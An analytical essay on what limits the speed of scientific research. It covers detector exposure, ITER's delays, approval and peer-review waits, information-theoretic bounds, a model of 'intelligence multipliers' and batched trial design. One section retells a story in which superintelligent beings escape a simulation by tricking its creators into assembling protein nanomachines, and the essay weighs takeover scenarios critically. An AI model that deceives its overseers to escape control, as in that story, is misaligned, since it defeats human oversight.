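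For the 2016 search, researchers had nearly halved the rate at which neutrinos from the atmosphere imitate a proton decay in the detector's latest phase. This helps because once such imitations become common, the lower limit on the proton's lifetime stops growing in proportion to exposure. Researchers can also use the same recordings to study new questions. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰* (2026) used 401 kiloton-years of data to look for decays that produce two pions, and set lower limits of 7.2 × 10³³ and 4.5 × 10³³ years.

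Physicists can't change how long a proton lives. If its lifetime is 10³⁶ years, they will need far more exposure (detector mass multiplied by running time) than they have now to observe a decay, however well they analyse the data.

### ITER and the time it takes to build

ITER is a fusion experiment under construction in southern France. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnets confine a plasma, a very hot gas whose atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. ITER is supposed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. Nobody can measure how such a plasma behaves until the machine exists.

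ITER's 2016 plan scheduled first plasma for 2025, full plasma current for 2033, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel meant to produce the 500 megawatts, for 2035. ITER (2024) proposed starting research in 2034, reaching full magnetic energy in 2036 and beginning deuterium-tritium operation in 2039.

By ITER's own comparison, the fusion reactor's new schedule delays full magnetic energy by about three years and deuterium-tritium operation by about four. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports a delay of about ten years, but this compares two different milestones. The plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, whereas in 2034 a much more complete machine is supposed to go straight into 27 months of research. The delay since the first plan is much longer, about 18 years according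 to *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

ITER attributes its delay to manufacturing, organisation and the pandemic, and mentions no surprise in plasma physics. It says that some parts had never been made before and proved harder than expected, and that faults required repairs. It also admits to problems with "project culture" and to planning that was too optimistic. The pandemic closed factories and disrupted shipping. ITER doesn't say how much of the delay each cause accounts for.

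The order of events suggests that ITER's plan was unrealistic from early on. ITER says it had been clear since October 2020 that a first plasma in 2025 was out of reach. According to Sözcü, leak tests revealed the best-known fault, cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shield, only at the end of 2021. The pipes had cracked because stress from bending and welding combined with chlorine left over from silver plating. That fault can't explain why the 2025 date was already out of reach a year earlier. The pandemic was less than a year old in October 2020, so difficult parts and optimistic planning probably explain more of the early delay, though ITER's account is too general to settle it.

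The faults then added to the delay. The project had to remove sections of the vessel that it had already installed, correct their welded edges and replace the pipes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035*. Regulation contributed less to the delay, though Physics World reports that the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding.

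Politics also shaped how ITER's members divided the manufacturing. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which relays an article in *The Economist*, cites the ITER scholar Michel Claessens on this. Each country insisted on making critical components, so production of the magnets alone is split among six members. A better agreement could have avoided this without any advance in science.

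More capable engineers might have foreseen the trouble with the chlorine, and a more capable planner might have set realistic dates. Practice has helped too. Channel 24's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that crews finished three years of repairs to the vessel's edges in 2026, and that in July they installed the sixth of nine vessel modules almost half a year ahead of schedule. Lifting that module into place still took 30 hours, and most of the machine's other systems will take years to finish.

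Physics does affect the building time, because it helps determine how large the machine must be. Larger plasmas hold their heat better, and ITER's tokamak has nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing ones. Stronger magnets allow a smaller design. Antena 3 reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a much smaller tokamak, expects its first plasma by 2027. Its machine will run in far shorter pulses than ITER, so researchers can't use it to answer all the same questions.

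### Transport

World Nuclear News' *Korea completes delivery of ITER vessel sectors* reports that one of ITER's vessel sections left the South Korean port of Ulsan on 24 August and reached the site on 8 November. The journey round the southern tip of Africa took 76 days. A load of several hundred tonnes can't go by air, but no law of physics requires it to be built so far from the site.

Waiting for deliveries can also slow research. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months for conventional work. The project's researchers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. If they are right, the time needed to make and test the proteins accounted for less than half of the six months.

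### Approval and peer review

Hebenstreit and colleagues write that ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. Their figures come from Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, who followed one research plan through ethics boards for 66 hospitals in 18 countries. The plan was for an observational study of brain injuries that tested no new treatment, and no board rejected it. The median approval time was 50 days where a hospital's local board decided and 138 days where a central board did. Across all hospitals the median was 114 days, but approval took one day in Serbia and Romania and 535 days at one British hospital.

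All of them reviewed the same plan, so the time needed to assess it can't explain a range from one day to 535. Differences in the rules explain some of it. The median was 98 days where one central approval covered the whole country, and 189 days where other hospitals also needed their own boards to review the whole plan again. These countries differ in other ways too, and a quick approval may be careless. Still, a country could probably save weeks by accepting a single review. Riskier studies, such as drug trials, may need more scrutiny.

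Waiting times at journals have similar causes. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an average of 17 weeks for peer review. The figure comes from *Duration and quality of the peer review process* (Huisman and Smits, 2017), which analysed 3,500 experiences that researchers had reported on a website. It covers only accepted papers and leaves out the time authors spent on revisions, which averaged 39 days. The sample may not represent all authors. Medical journals took 12 weeks and economics journals 25.

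The six hours of work per review is an assumption from *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021), based on surveys of reviewers that had given 5, 6 and 8.5 hours. Aczel and colleagues also assume that an accepted paper gets three reviews, or 18 hours of work. Seventeen weeks contain 680 working hours, so reviewing takes up less than 3% of them even if the reviewers work one after another.

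Faster reading would therefore save very little time, but giving reviewers a reason to start sooner might save more. Huisman and Smits cite a study in which payments to reviewers cut the median wait for a journal's first response from 90 to 70 days. The share of authors who waited over six months fell from 16% to 1%.

Hebenstreit and colleagues give an average of 199 days from preprint, a version that researchers post online before review, to publication. The figure comes from L. Manganaro's 2024 article in the journal *Scientometrics*, *The true latency of biomedical research papers*. It covers more of the process than the 17 weeks, because it also includes the time spent on revisions and at any journals that rejected the paper after it was posted.

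### What can shorten each delay

| Cause of delay | Example | What could shorten it | What could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process runs at its own speed | Bacteria growing into a colony, or a part wearing out | A faster strain, earlier detection, or heat if the failure mechanism stays the same | More thought about the same strain, conditions and way of reading the result |
| A weak signal must build up | Light from a faint galaxy | A larger telescope or a quieter detector | Better analysis, once it uses all the information in the readings |
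| A rare event must happen | Proton decay | A larger detector, or better use of recorded data | Anything done to the proton |
| Someone must build the apparatus | ITER | Better quality control, simpler division of work, or a smaller design | Better plasma theory, while the parts of a fixed design are still unfinished |
| Materials must travel | A vessel section shipped from South Korea | Manufacture near the site, or better planning of orders | Air freight, for a load of several hundred tonnes |
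| People must approve | Ethics review or peer review | One review that all hospitals accept, or payment for prompt reviewers | Faster work by researchers who have already submitted everything |

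## Can a better reasoner do with fewer experiments?

A better reasoner may need fewer experiments, even if nobody can make each one shorter. Someone who learned more from each of the microbiologist's plates might finish in three rounds instead of ten, and someone who could work out the right gene from published papers might need only one round to check it. How much time this could save depends on how much people overlook in the results they have and how well they already choose what to test next.

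### A message from the stars

The best-known argument that people overlook nearly everything they could infer from their data is a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute. A few months after the story appeared, Kelly criticized the institute's scenario of mail-ordered proteins.

In the story, humanity is the superior intelligence. The average person has an IQ of 140 by today's standard, and physicists of Einstein's ability are common. One night stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, in what looks like a binary code. The code stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, and turns out to form a grid, something like a single picture. After scientists study it for ten years, two theories survive. One is that the picture is a view of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a cellular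 automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule.

Then a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits refute the automaton theories. The third picture shows how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth the scientists see almost exactly what they expected. Much later they realise that they probably live in a simulation run by slow and rather dim creatures. They work out the creatures' psychology and physics, get onto their version of the internet, and trick one of them into mixing vials of proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines. For the creatures, all this happens in the three days after they first try to talk.

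Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein never got "within a million light-years" of using his observations efficiently. He agrees that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data, but says that people who raise this point wrongly assume the limit must be close to what humans already manage, when it could be far higher.

That is a fair point about limits, and it applies to Kelly, who never estimated how much a better reader could learn from the existing literature on ageing. But the story can't provide that estimate, because Yudkowsky invented both the message and what it revealed. His scientists also bring all of human mathematics and physics to the problem. Even so, a planet of geniuses thought for ten years without being able to decide between the two theories, until about two minutes of new data settled the question.

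### How much one result can tell

The limit that Yudkowsky accepts is that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Suppose a reasoner thinks that the answer will be yes with probability p. If it is yes, she drops the hypotheses that predicted no, which held 1 − p of the probability between them. If it is no, she drops the others, which held p. On average she expects to eliminate

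p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The average share of probability eliminated is largest, at 50%, when p is one half. A surprising answer can eliminate more. If she was 90% sure of a yes and gets a no, that answer eliminates 90% of the probability. But she expects a no only one time in ten, so on average her question eliminates just 18%.

A related limit comes from counting. A test with k possible outcomes can sort hypotheses into at most k groups, two such tests into k² groups, and m tests into k^m. To tell N hypotheses apart, she needs a different series of results for each, so

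m ≥ log N ÷ log k

Telling a million hypotheses apart therefore takes at least 20 yes/no tests, since 2¹⁹ is about 524,000 and 2²⁰ is just over a million. Two tests would be enough if each had a thousand possible outcomes. If all the hypotheses are open before testing, no reasoner, however intelligent, can use fewer tests than this minimum, even by choosing each test after seeing the last result.

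Intelligence can reduce the uncertainty about which hypothesis is true before testing starts. Suppose careful reading lets her put 90% of the probability on one hypothesis and spread the rest evenly over the other 999,999. She tests the favourite first. Nine times out of ten she has her answer, and otherwise she needs about 20 more tests, so on average she needs about three. This works only if her confidence is justified. If such favourites are right only half the time, she will need about eleven tests on average, and her reading will have saved fewer tests than she expected.

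Errors in the tests raise the minimum. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 how much an unreliable answer can tell. A yes/no result that is wrong a fraction e of the time carries at most

1 + e·log₂ e + (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) bits

If one result in ten is wrong, each result carries at most 0.53 bits, so she needs at least 38 tests instead of 20. If four in ten are wrong, she needs at least nearly 700, and if half are wrong, she learns nothing from the results. With one error in ten, she could run each of the 20 tests five times and take the majority result, but that takes 100 tests and still leaves about a one in six chance that at least one of the 20 answers is wrong. A cleverer scheme could save at most about three fifths of those 100 tests.

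These minimums are low compared with real research, where a team may run thousands of experiments. But researchers can reach them only with tests that split the remaining hypotheses evenly, and they often don't have such tests.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In the most disputed sentence of *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. He says it would be considering the theory directly, though perhaps not as the dominant hypothesis compared with Newton's mechanics. If it saw a bent blade of grass, he adds, it might guess the theory from the first frame.

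The number of bits alone doesn't rule this out. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, contains over seven million bits, while one of Yudkowsky's defenders guesses that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. But most of the seven million bits have nothing to do with gravity, and Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

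*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, grants that the first few frames would teach one a great deal. From two frames of a turning apple it might infer that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and from three that things can accelerate. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, because frame 21 looks much as anyone would predict from the first 20.

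The physicist then asks what the webcam could show about gravity. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two falling apples don't visibly move toward each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and start half a metre apart, the force between them is under three trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. (The post's own figure is roughly ten times smaller because of a slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. To measure the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a heavy lead ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

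To explain the apple's fall by Newton's law of gravity, the machine would also have to assume that there was an object off the screen some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything it could see. It could explain the fall more simply by assuming that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulled on everything with a constant force. The physicist's two sample pictures, of an apple and of some grass, were computer graphics made without using Newton's law or relativity, so a machine that inferred relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were produced.

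Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is harder still. For an apple near the ground, the two predictions differ by about one part in a billion, which over a fall of one metre is roughly a nanometre. A webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. Bayes' rule shows what follows when two hypotheses A and B predict the same data:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

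The fraction equals one, so the odds don't change. A thousand more frames or a thousand more years of thinking about them would not help. The reasoner can prefer the simpler theory or look for a situation where the predictions differ. For relativity, astronomers found such situations in the orbit of Mercury, which turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and in starlight that passes close to the sun.

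The commenters mostly argue about which theory is simpler. One suggests that relativity might be at least as natural as Newton's theory to a mind that had mastered all of mathematics, and that people may think otherwise only because of how they learn physics. The physicist accepts this for someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for a machine with three pictures. Another points out that a full explanation of a video must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more bits than the laws of physics. A machine that selects the shortest overall explanation might therefore choose the wrong laws if they made the rest easier to describe.

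The post partly criticizes a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made: that the machine would find Newton's law very likely and relativity fairly likely. He said only that relativity would be on the machine's list of theories, which is hard to refute, since a reasoner with enough mathematics can list almost any theory. But listing a theory doesn't save any experiments, because a reasoner can skip a test only if it is confident of the result, and nothing in three frames could give it that confidence about relativity.

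As the physicist points out, no real AI would start from three frames. It would start from the scientific literature, so the practical question is how many answers the literature already contains. Mercury supports Yudkowsky here, because astronomers had recorded the anomaly decades before Einstein explained it. A commenter adds that astronomers can work out what a distant star contains from a little of its light. The physicist replies that they can do so only because of earlier experiments on Earth. Both are right, and a better reasoner would get the most from old data in fields where people have already done such experiments.

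### Choosing the next experiment

A better reasoner can also get more from each new experiment by choosing it well. Suppose a chemist has a thousand concentrations of a drug, in rising order, and wants the weakest one that stops a bacterium from growing. Each test takes a night. If she starts with the weakest and works upwards, she will need about 500 nights on average. If she starts in the middle and discards half of the range each time, she will need ten. (She could also test all thousand in one night, if she had enough dishes.)

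Computer scientists use the term *active learning* for algorithms that choose their own data in this way. *Bayesian experimental design* applies the same idea to messier problems. The algorithm keeps a probability for each hypothesis and calculates for every available experiment

expected information = uncertainty about the result − the part of it that would remain if the true hypothesis were known

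Apart from noise, the most informative experiment is the one whose result the hypotheses disagree about most. An error-free yes/no test that splits the hypotheses into two equally probable groups yields one bit of information. One that checks only a single hypothesis out of a thousand equally likely ones yields about 0.011 bits on average, nearly 90 times less.

In 2004 Ross King and colleagues reported an early laboratory test in which a robot chose its own experiments to find out what certain yeast genes do. Choosing experiments at random cost a hundred times as much as the robot's method, and always choosing the cheapest experiment cost three times as much. These figures are for money rather than time, and much of the hundredfold saving probably came from avoiding expensive chemicals, since the cheapest-first rule also did far better than chance. The robot's choices were only about as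 good as those people made on the same problem.

How many experiments a better reasoner can save depends on how far current researchers are from the minimum. Finding the right one among a million hypotheses takes about 20 yes/no tests if each test rules out half of those remaining. If current researchers would need 25 tests, a better reasoner can save at most five. If they would need 2,000, it could in principle cut the number a hundredfold. Savings should be largest where so many variables interact that no one can see which test would split the hypotheses, and smallest where a good scientist already halves the range by habit.

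### Luuk's model

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to set an upper limit on how many experiments better reasoning can save. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, argues against the idea that a superintelligent machine could quickly gain decisive power by inventing new technology. In his model, an agent tests hypotheses from a pool, one at a time. A fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, meaning that testing them would lead to an improvement, and testing the rest would waste time.

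Intelligence in the model is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best productive hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its overall chance of a productive test is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

A test takes the same time whoever chooses it. The more intelligent agent's speed-up, which Luuk calls the intelligence multiplier, is then simply the ratio of the two chances:

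M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] ÷ [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

Luuk gives his "regular" agent a β of 0.1 and his "superintelligent" one 0.9. If half the hypotheses in the pool are productive, the agents choose a productive one 55% and 95% of the time, respectively. The speed-up is only 1.7, because even careless choices often succeed. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the rates are 10.9% and 90.1%, and the speed-up is 8.3. As the productive share, r, shrinks towards zero, the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

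He then simulated the search 100 times in each of six settings. The agent starts with some of 100 real hypotheses already established. Most settings also include useless hypotheses, up to nine for every real one. The agent can't test some hypotheses until it has confirmed others, and the value of each depends on the rest. In two of the settings, ten hypotheses on which many others depend also need slow approval. He measured the time until the agent had made every improvement it could find. A "perfect" agent with β = 1 gives the best possible result.

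| Setting | Time per test | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up | Perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8x | 11.4 |
| Most knowledge in place, many useless hypotheses | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5x | 11.7 |
| Digital | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6x | 9.4 |
| Digital, with approvals | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8x | 50.3 |
| Physical | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9x | 902 |
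| Physical, with approvals | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5x | 1,732 |

Luuk stresses that even the perfect agent needs 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. The agent runs about nine tests in both settings, so the gap comes almost entirely from his decision to make a physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one. The result therefore illustrates his premise but doesn't add evidence for it.

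The number of tests is more informative. In the physical setting, the regular agent needs about 88 tests and the superintelligent one about ten. If each test takes a month, better choices alone cut the project from over seven years to less than ten months. Even better choices could save little more time, since the perfect agent still needs nine months. This supports Luuk's view that a superintelligent machine would still face a slow series of tests.

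As expected from Amdahl's law, the approvals reduce the speed-up. They delay both agents, but the delay takes up a much larger share of the superintelligent agent's time because that agent spends so little time on useless tests. In the digital setting, the speed-up falls from 8.6 to 2.8.

The ceiling of 9 is much less secure than it looks in the table, because it is just the ratio of two values of β that Luuk chose. Within the model, it does hold however hard the task is, as he says. But a β of 0.1 means that the regular agent finds the best productive hypothesis at least one time in ten, even among a billion useless ones. Luuk himself cites an estimate of about 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, and no chemist picks the best of those one time in ten.

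If the weaker agent has no insight at all, β_low is zero and the formula becomes

M = β_high ÷ r + 1 − β_high

With a β of 0.9, the superintelligent agent is then about 90 times as fast when one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, and 900,000 times as fast when one in a million is. The ratio grows without limit as productive hypotheses become rarer. Luuk excludes this case by requiring β_low to be above zero. The least intelligent agent in his simulations has a β of 0.0009, which raises the ceiling to 1,000, and the largest speed-up he observed over it was 82. Real researchers are far better than random, but they probably get worse at spotting a productive hypothesis as the number of unproductive ones grows, and if so, no fixed ceiling applies. Luuk doesn't provide the measurements the model would need of how often scientists in different fields choose a productive experiment.

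Another assumption is that each test accepts or rejects a single hypothesis. Luuk acknowledges that real experiments can inform a scientist about many hypotheses at once, but says this would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, which his range of multipliers already covers. The counting bound suggests that the factor grows with the number of hypotheses. Finding the one true hypothesis among a million takes about 500,000 tests on average if each test checks one hypothesis, and about 20 if each test rules out half of those remaining. With a billion hypotheses, the figures are 500 million and 30. Luuk's answer does hold for his perfect agent, which never wastes a test, but he says this agent is unrealistic because nobody with incomplete knowledge could choose tests so well.

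Whether researchers can halve the possibilities with one test depends on the field. A laboratory looking for one infected blood sample among a thousand can mix 500 of them and test the mixture. An engineer with a thousand engine designs can't combine 500 of them into one engine to test together.

Luuk calls the fixed time per test his model's strongest assumption. He argues that a new method would itself need slow tests before anyone could trust it, but concedes that later experiments might then become much faster, which the simulation leaves out.

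### Working at the first attempt

A reasoner would save the most experiments if it could design something complicated that worked the first time, as the proteins do in Yudkowsky's story and in the Singularity Institute's scenario. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* (2023) argues that this could not happen with nanobots, molecule-sized machines that can copy themselves, because the design would depend on facts about how such machinery behaves that nobody has measured yet. Someone would first have to run experiments in a good laboratory, build prototypes and find out in detail why they failed.

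The post discusses an obvious counterexample, which is that an experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board, have a factory make it, and have a good chance of it working the first time. According to the post, this is possible because the board consists of chips that behave extremely predictably when used as specified. Nobody has a catalogue of well-tested parts for nanomachines. An engineer therefore needs many more trials when the parts themselves are new than when combining familiar parts in a new way, which takes few.

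The first commenter under the post objects that people reasoned the same way about protein folding, and recalls sceptics saying in 2008 that even a superintelligence would be very unlikely to solve it. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was far from a superintelligence, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as well as laboratories could measure them. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that some problem needs experiments. However, AlphaFold 2 was trained on well over a hundred thousand protein structures that scientists had measured over about fifty years. Later researchers could skip many experiments because earlier researchers had done so many of the right kind, and no such collection exists for nanomachines.

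Another commenter notes that AlphaFold 2 still makes errors, and that errors accumulate in a design that nobody tests along the way. Suppose a machine has 100 new parts, all of which must work. If the designer is right about each part 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the machine works at the first attempt only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it works 90% of the time. A better reasoner gains most in cases like this, because a tenfold cut in the error rate turns a probable failure into a probable success.

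She could also allow for what she doesn't know by adding backups and wide safety margins, as suggested by a commenter who expects more from a superintelligence. Such precautions let engineers build bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. If each of the 100 parts had a backup that was equally reliable and failed independently, the chance of success would rise from 37% to 99%. But backups help only against separate mistakes. If the designer is wrong about how all such parts behave in water, for example, the parts and their backups will fail together. This kind of mistake is more likely with something new.

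A workshop exercise in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* shows how much can depend on what counts as a try. Participants must say where to put a cup on the floor to catch a metal ball that the organiser will roll down a toy ramp and off the edge. They get only one full run, but they may measure anything and do partial runs, such as stopping the ball at the bottom of the ramp.

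Suppose the ramp drops 30 centimetres and ends 80 centimetres above the floor. A participant who treats the ball as sliding without friction will calculate that it leaves the ramp at 2.4 metres per second and lands 98 centimetres away. But a rolling ball puts part of its energy into spinning, so a solid one would leave at about 2.05 metres per second and land at 83 centimetres, well short of the cup. Friction and the shape of the track would also change the answer. A participant who measures the ball's speed at the bottom of the ramp doesn't need to calculate any of these effects, because where the ball lands depends almost entirely on that speed and the height of the fall.

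The cup may then catch the ball on the first attempt, but only after several small experiments. A superintelligent designer of nanomachines could aim for the same result by working out which few properties the design depends on and asking a laboratory to measure only those. That might replace years of failed prototypes. It would still take laboratory time, because the laboratory has to make a new part before measuring it, though many of the measurements could be done in parallel.

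## Can experiments be run side by side instead of one after another?

A lab can grow a thousand cultures in the same night as one, but each culture still takes the whole night. Whether the extra cultures shorten a project depends on its serial depth, meaning the number of rounds that must be run one after another, and on whether researchers can reduce that number by planning more tests for each round.

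The microbiologist can run rounds side by side, even though each result determines which gene she alters next, if each plate has only two possible outcomes and she already knows which gene she would alter after each. She prepares both follow-up plates in advance and grows them on the same night as the first. In the morning she reads the first plate, then reads the follow-up that matches its result and throws the other away. Three plates a night cover two rounds, so she finishes in five nights instead of ten, using 15 plates, five of which are wasted. To finish in one night she would need 1,023 plates, one for every situation she might reach, and 1,013 of them would be wasted.

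This works only if she can list the possible results beforehand. If each plate had twenty possible outcomes, covering two rounds a night would take 21 plates. If she gets a result she didn't expect, she has no follow-up ready and must wait another night.

### Buying time with extra tests

A search for a threshold shows the exchange on a larger scale. Suppose a chemist has a dial with a million settings, and a reaction runs only at or above a certain setting. Each test takes a night and shows only whether the reaction runs at the setting she tried.

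With one test a night, she starts in the middle and halves the range each time. With nine tests, she can try settings 100,000, 200,000 and so on up to 900,000, and the first night narrows the range to 100,000 settings. The second night narrows it to 10,000, and the sixth to one. In general, P tests cut the range into P + 1 parts, so the number of rounds for N settings is

rounds = log N ÷ log(P + 1), rounded up

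| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

The first few extra tests save most of the time. Going from one test a night to nine saves 14 nights and adds 34 tests in total, while going from 99 to 999 saves one night and adds 1,701. To halve the number of nights, the chemist has to roughly square the number of tests per night. A night with 999 tests narrows the range only as much as ten nights with one test each.

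Some searches can be done in one round without more tests than they would need one after another. A laboratory looking for the one infected blood sample among a thousand can number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits. It makes ten mixtures, the first from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. It tests all ten on the same night, and writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative gives the infected sample's number. Each mixture is worth testing whatever the results of the other nine, whereas in the threshold search the best second setting to try depends on the result of the first.

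### Problems that need few rounds

Medical trials are an important case because doctors may have to wait months to see whether a treatment worked. Statisticians study them as *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options whose average payoffs are unknown. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) considered a trial of two treatments, in which doctors want to find the better one while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. The *regret* is the total benefit lost by not giving everyone the better treatment from the start.

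If the doctors could see each patient's result before treating the next, they could adjust after every patient. In the batched version, they treat a whole group and see the results together. Perchet and colleagues propose a simple policy in which half of each group gets each treatment until one is clearly better, and everyone afterwards gets that one. If neither is clearly better by the last group, that whole group gets whichever treatment has done better so far.

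With T patients and M batches, the regret in the worst case is about

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

apart from constant and logarithmic factors, and no other policy with M batches can do substantially better. For 10,000 patients, the formula gives these values:

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 460 |
| 3 | 190 |
| 4 | 140 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 10,000 (one patient at a time) | 100 |

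The formula leaves out constants, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. Even so, three or four rounds give the doctors most of the benefit of 10,000.

They can do this because a large difference between treatments shows up in a small group, and a small difference does each patient little harm before it is detected. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients, so the doctors lose little by waiting for the sample to grow severalfold before looking again. The best plan therefore starts with a small batch and makes each later one much larger. With three batches, the first decision comes after roughly 190 of the 10,000 patients and the second after roughly 2,700.

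Using fewer batches can save years. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that checks people for sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention. With their batches, the study would take a year and a half. With UCB2, a standard algorithm that adjusts more often, it might use 56 batches and take 28 years. UCB2 had lower regret in most of their simulations, but with normally distributed outcomes and between 10,000 and 40,000 participants, five well-chosen batches did better than UCB2 did with about 50.

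*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options. It also found that choosing each batch's size based on earlier results hardly improves on fixing all the sizes in advance. In a simulation with 50,000 trials and three options, using four batches did almost as well as an algorithm that adjusted after every trial.

A stricter standard requires the best possible result on each problem, not only in the worst case. The number of batches needed to meet it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of trials, which is about 11 for 50,000 trials. Beyond that, according to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), even unlimited further batches would reduce regret by at most a constant factor.

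All of this assumes that early patients resemble later ones. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) covers the case where the best treatment depends on the patient's characteristics. If patients arrive at random, a handful of batches is again enough. If the mix of patients can change in the worst possible way, the number of batches needed grows with the square root of the number of patients, which is 100 for 10,000 patients, because doctors may have learned little from the early groups about later patients.

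### Problems that need many rounds

In other problems, running more tests at once hardly reduces the number of rounds. The best-studied example is convex optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface that may have thousands of dimensions. Each test gives the surface's height and slope at one point. In the early 1990s Arkadi Nemirovski asked how much running many tests at once would help.

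He constructed a surface on which it helps very little. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, explain how it works. The surface is built from N secret directions, v₁ to v_N, and its height at a point x is the largest of the terms

v₁·x − γ, v₂·x − 2γ, …, v_N·x − Nγ

where γ is a small positive number. A query shows only the largest term. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any guess, so all the unknown products v·x are close to zero. The first term is then the largest, because it has the least subtracted from it, and the query reveals v₁ and nothing about the rest. Only someone who knows v₁ can choose a point where the second term is the largest. A million simultaneous queries in the first round would all reveal the same v₁, so finding N directions takes about N rounds.

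Bubeck and colleagues show that making many queries at once is essentially no better than making one at a time in searches of up to about √d rounds, where d is the number of dimensions of the space being searched, ignoring logarithmic factors. It does help in longer searches. Balkanski and Singer had already proved the same limit for searches of up to about the cube root of d rounds in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018). According to *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018), Nemirovski conjectured that in very precise searches, K queries per round could reduce the number of rounds by a factor of at most about ln K, which is about seven for a thousand queries.

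Intelligence can't overcome these limits if the searcher knows only the surface's general type. In *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, Liu (2026) allows unlimited computation between rounds and still finds that, in sufficiently high dimensions, making many queries at once doesn't substantially reduce the number of rounds. This comes close to proving that some searches have the "irreducible" number of repetitions that Amodei wrote about.

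But the proofs concern the worst possible surface, and they require a very large number of dimensions. If each round has as many queries as there are dimensions, Bubeck and colleagues' theorem guarantees that ten rounds are too few for a good answer only when there are about two million dimensions or more. The constants in such proofs tend to be loose, so fewer dimensions might be enough, but a chemist varying ten ingredients has only about ten. She may also know things about her reaction that rule out the worst surfaces.

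### Telling them apart in a laboratory

Whether experiments can run side by side depends mainly on whether each would be informative whatever the others showed. A farmer comparing twenty varieties of wheat learns something about each variety from its own plot, and no plot has to wait for another. Screening a library of compounds against a bacterium is similar. These projects have a serial depth of one or a few rounds, and with a larger field or more robots, researchers can finish them in little more time than a single test takes.

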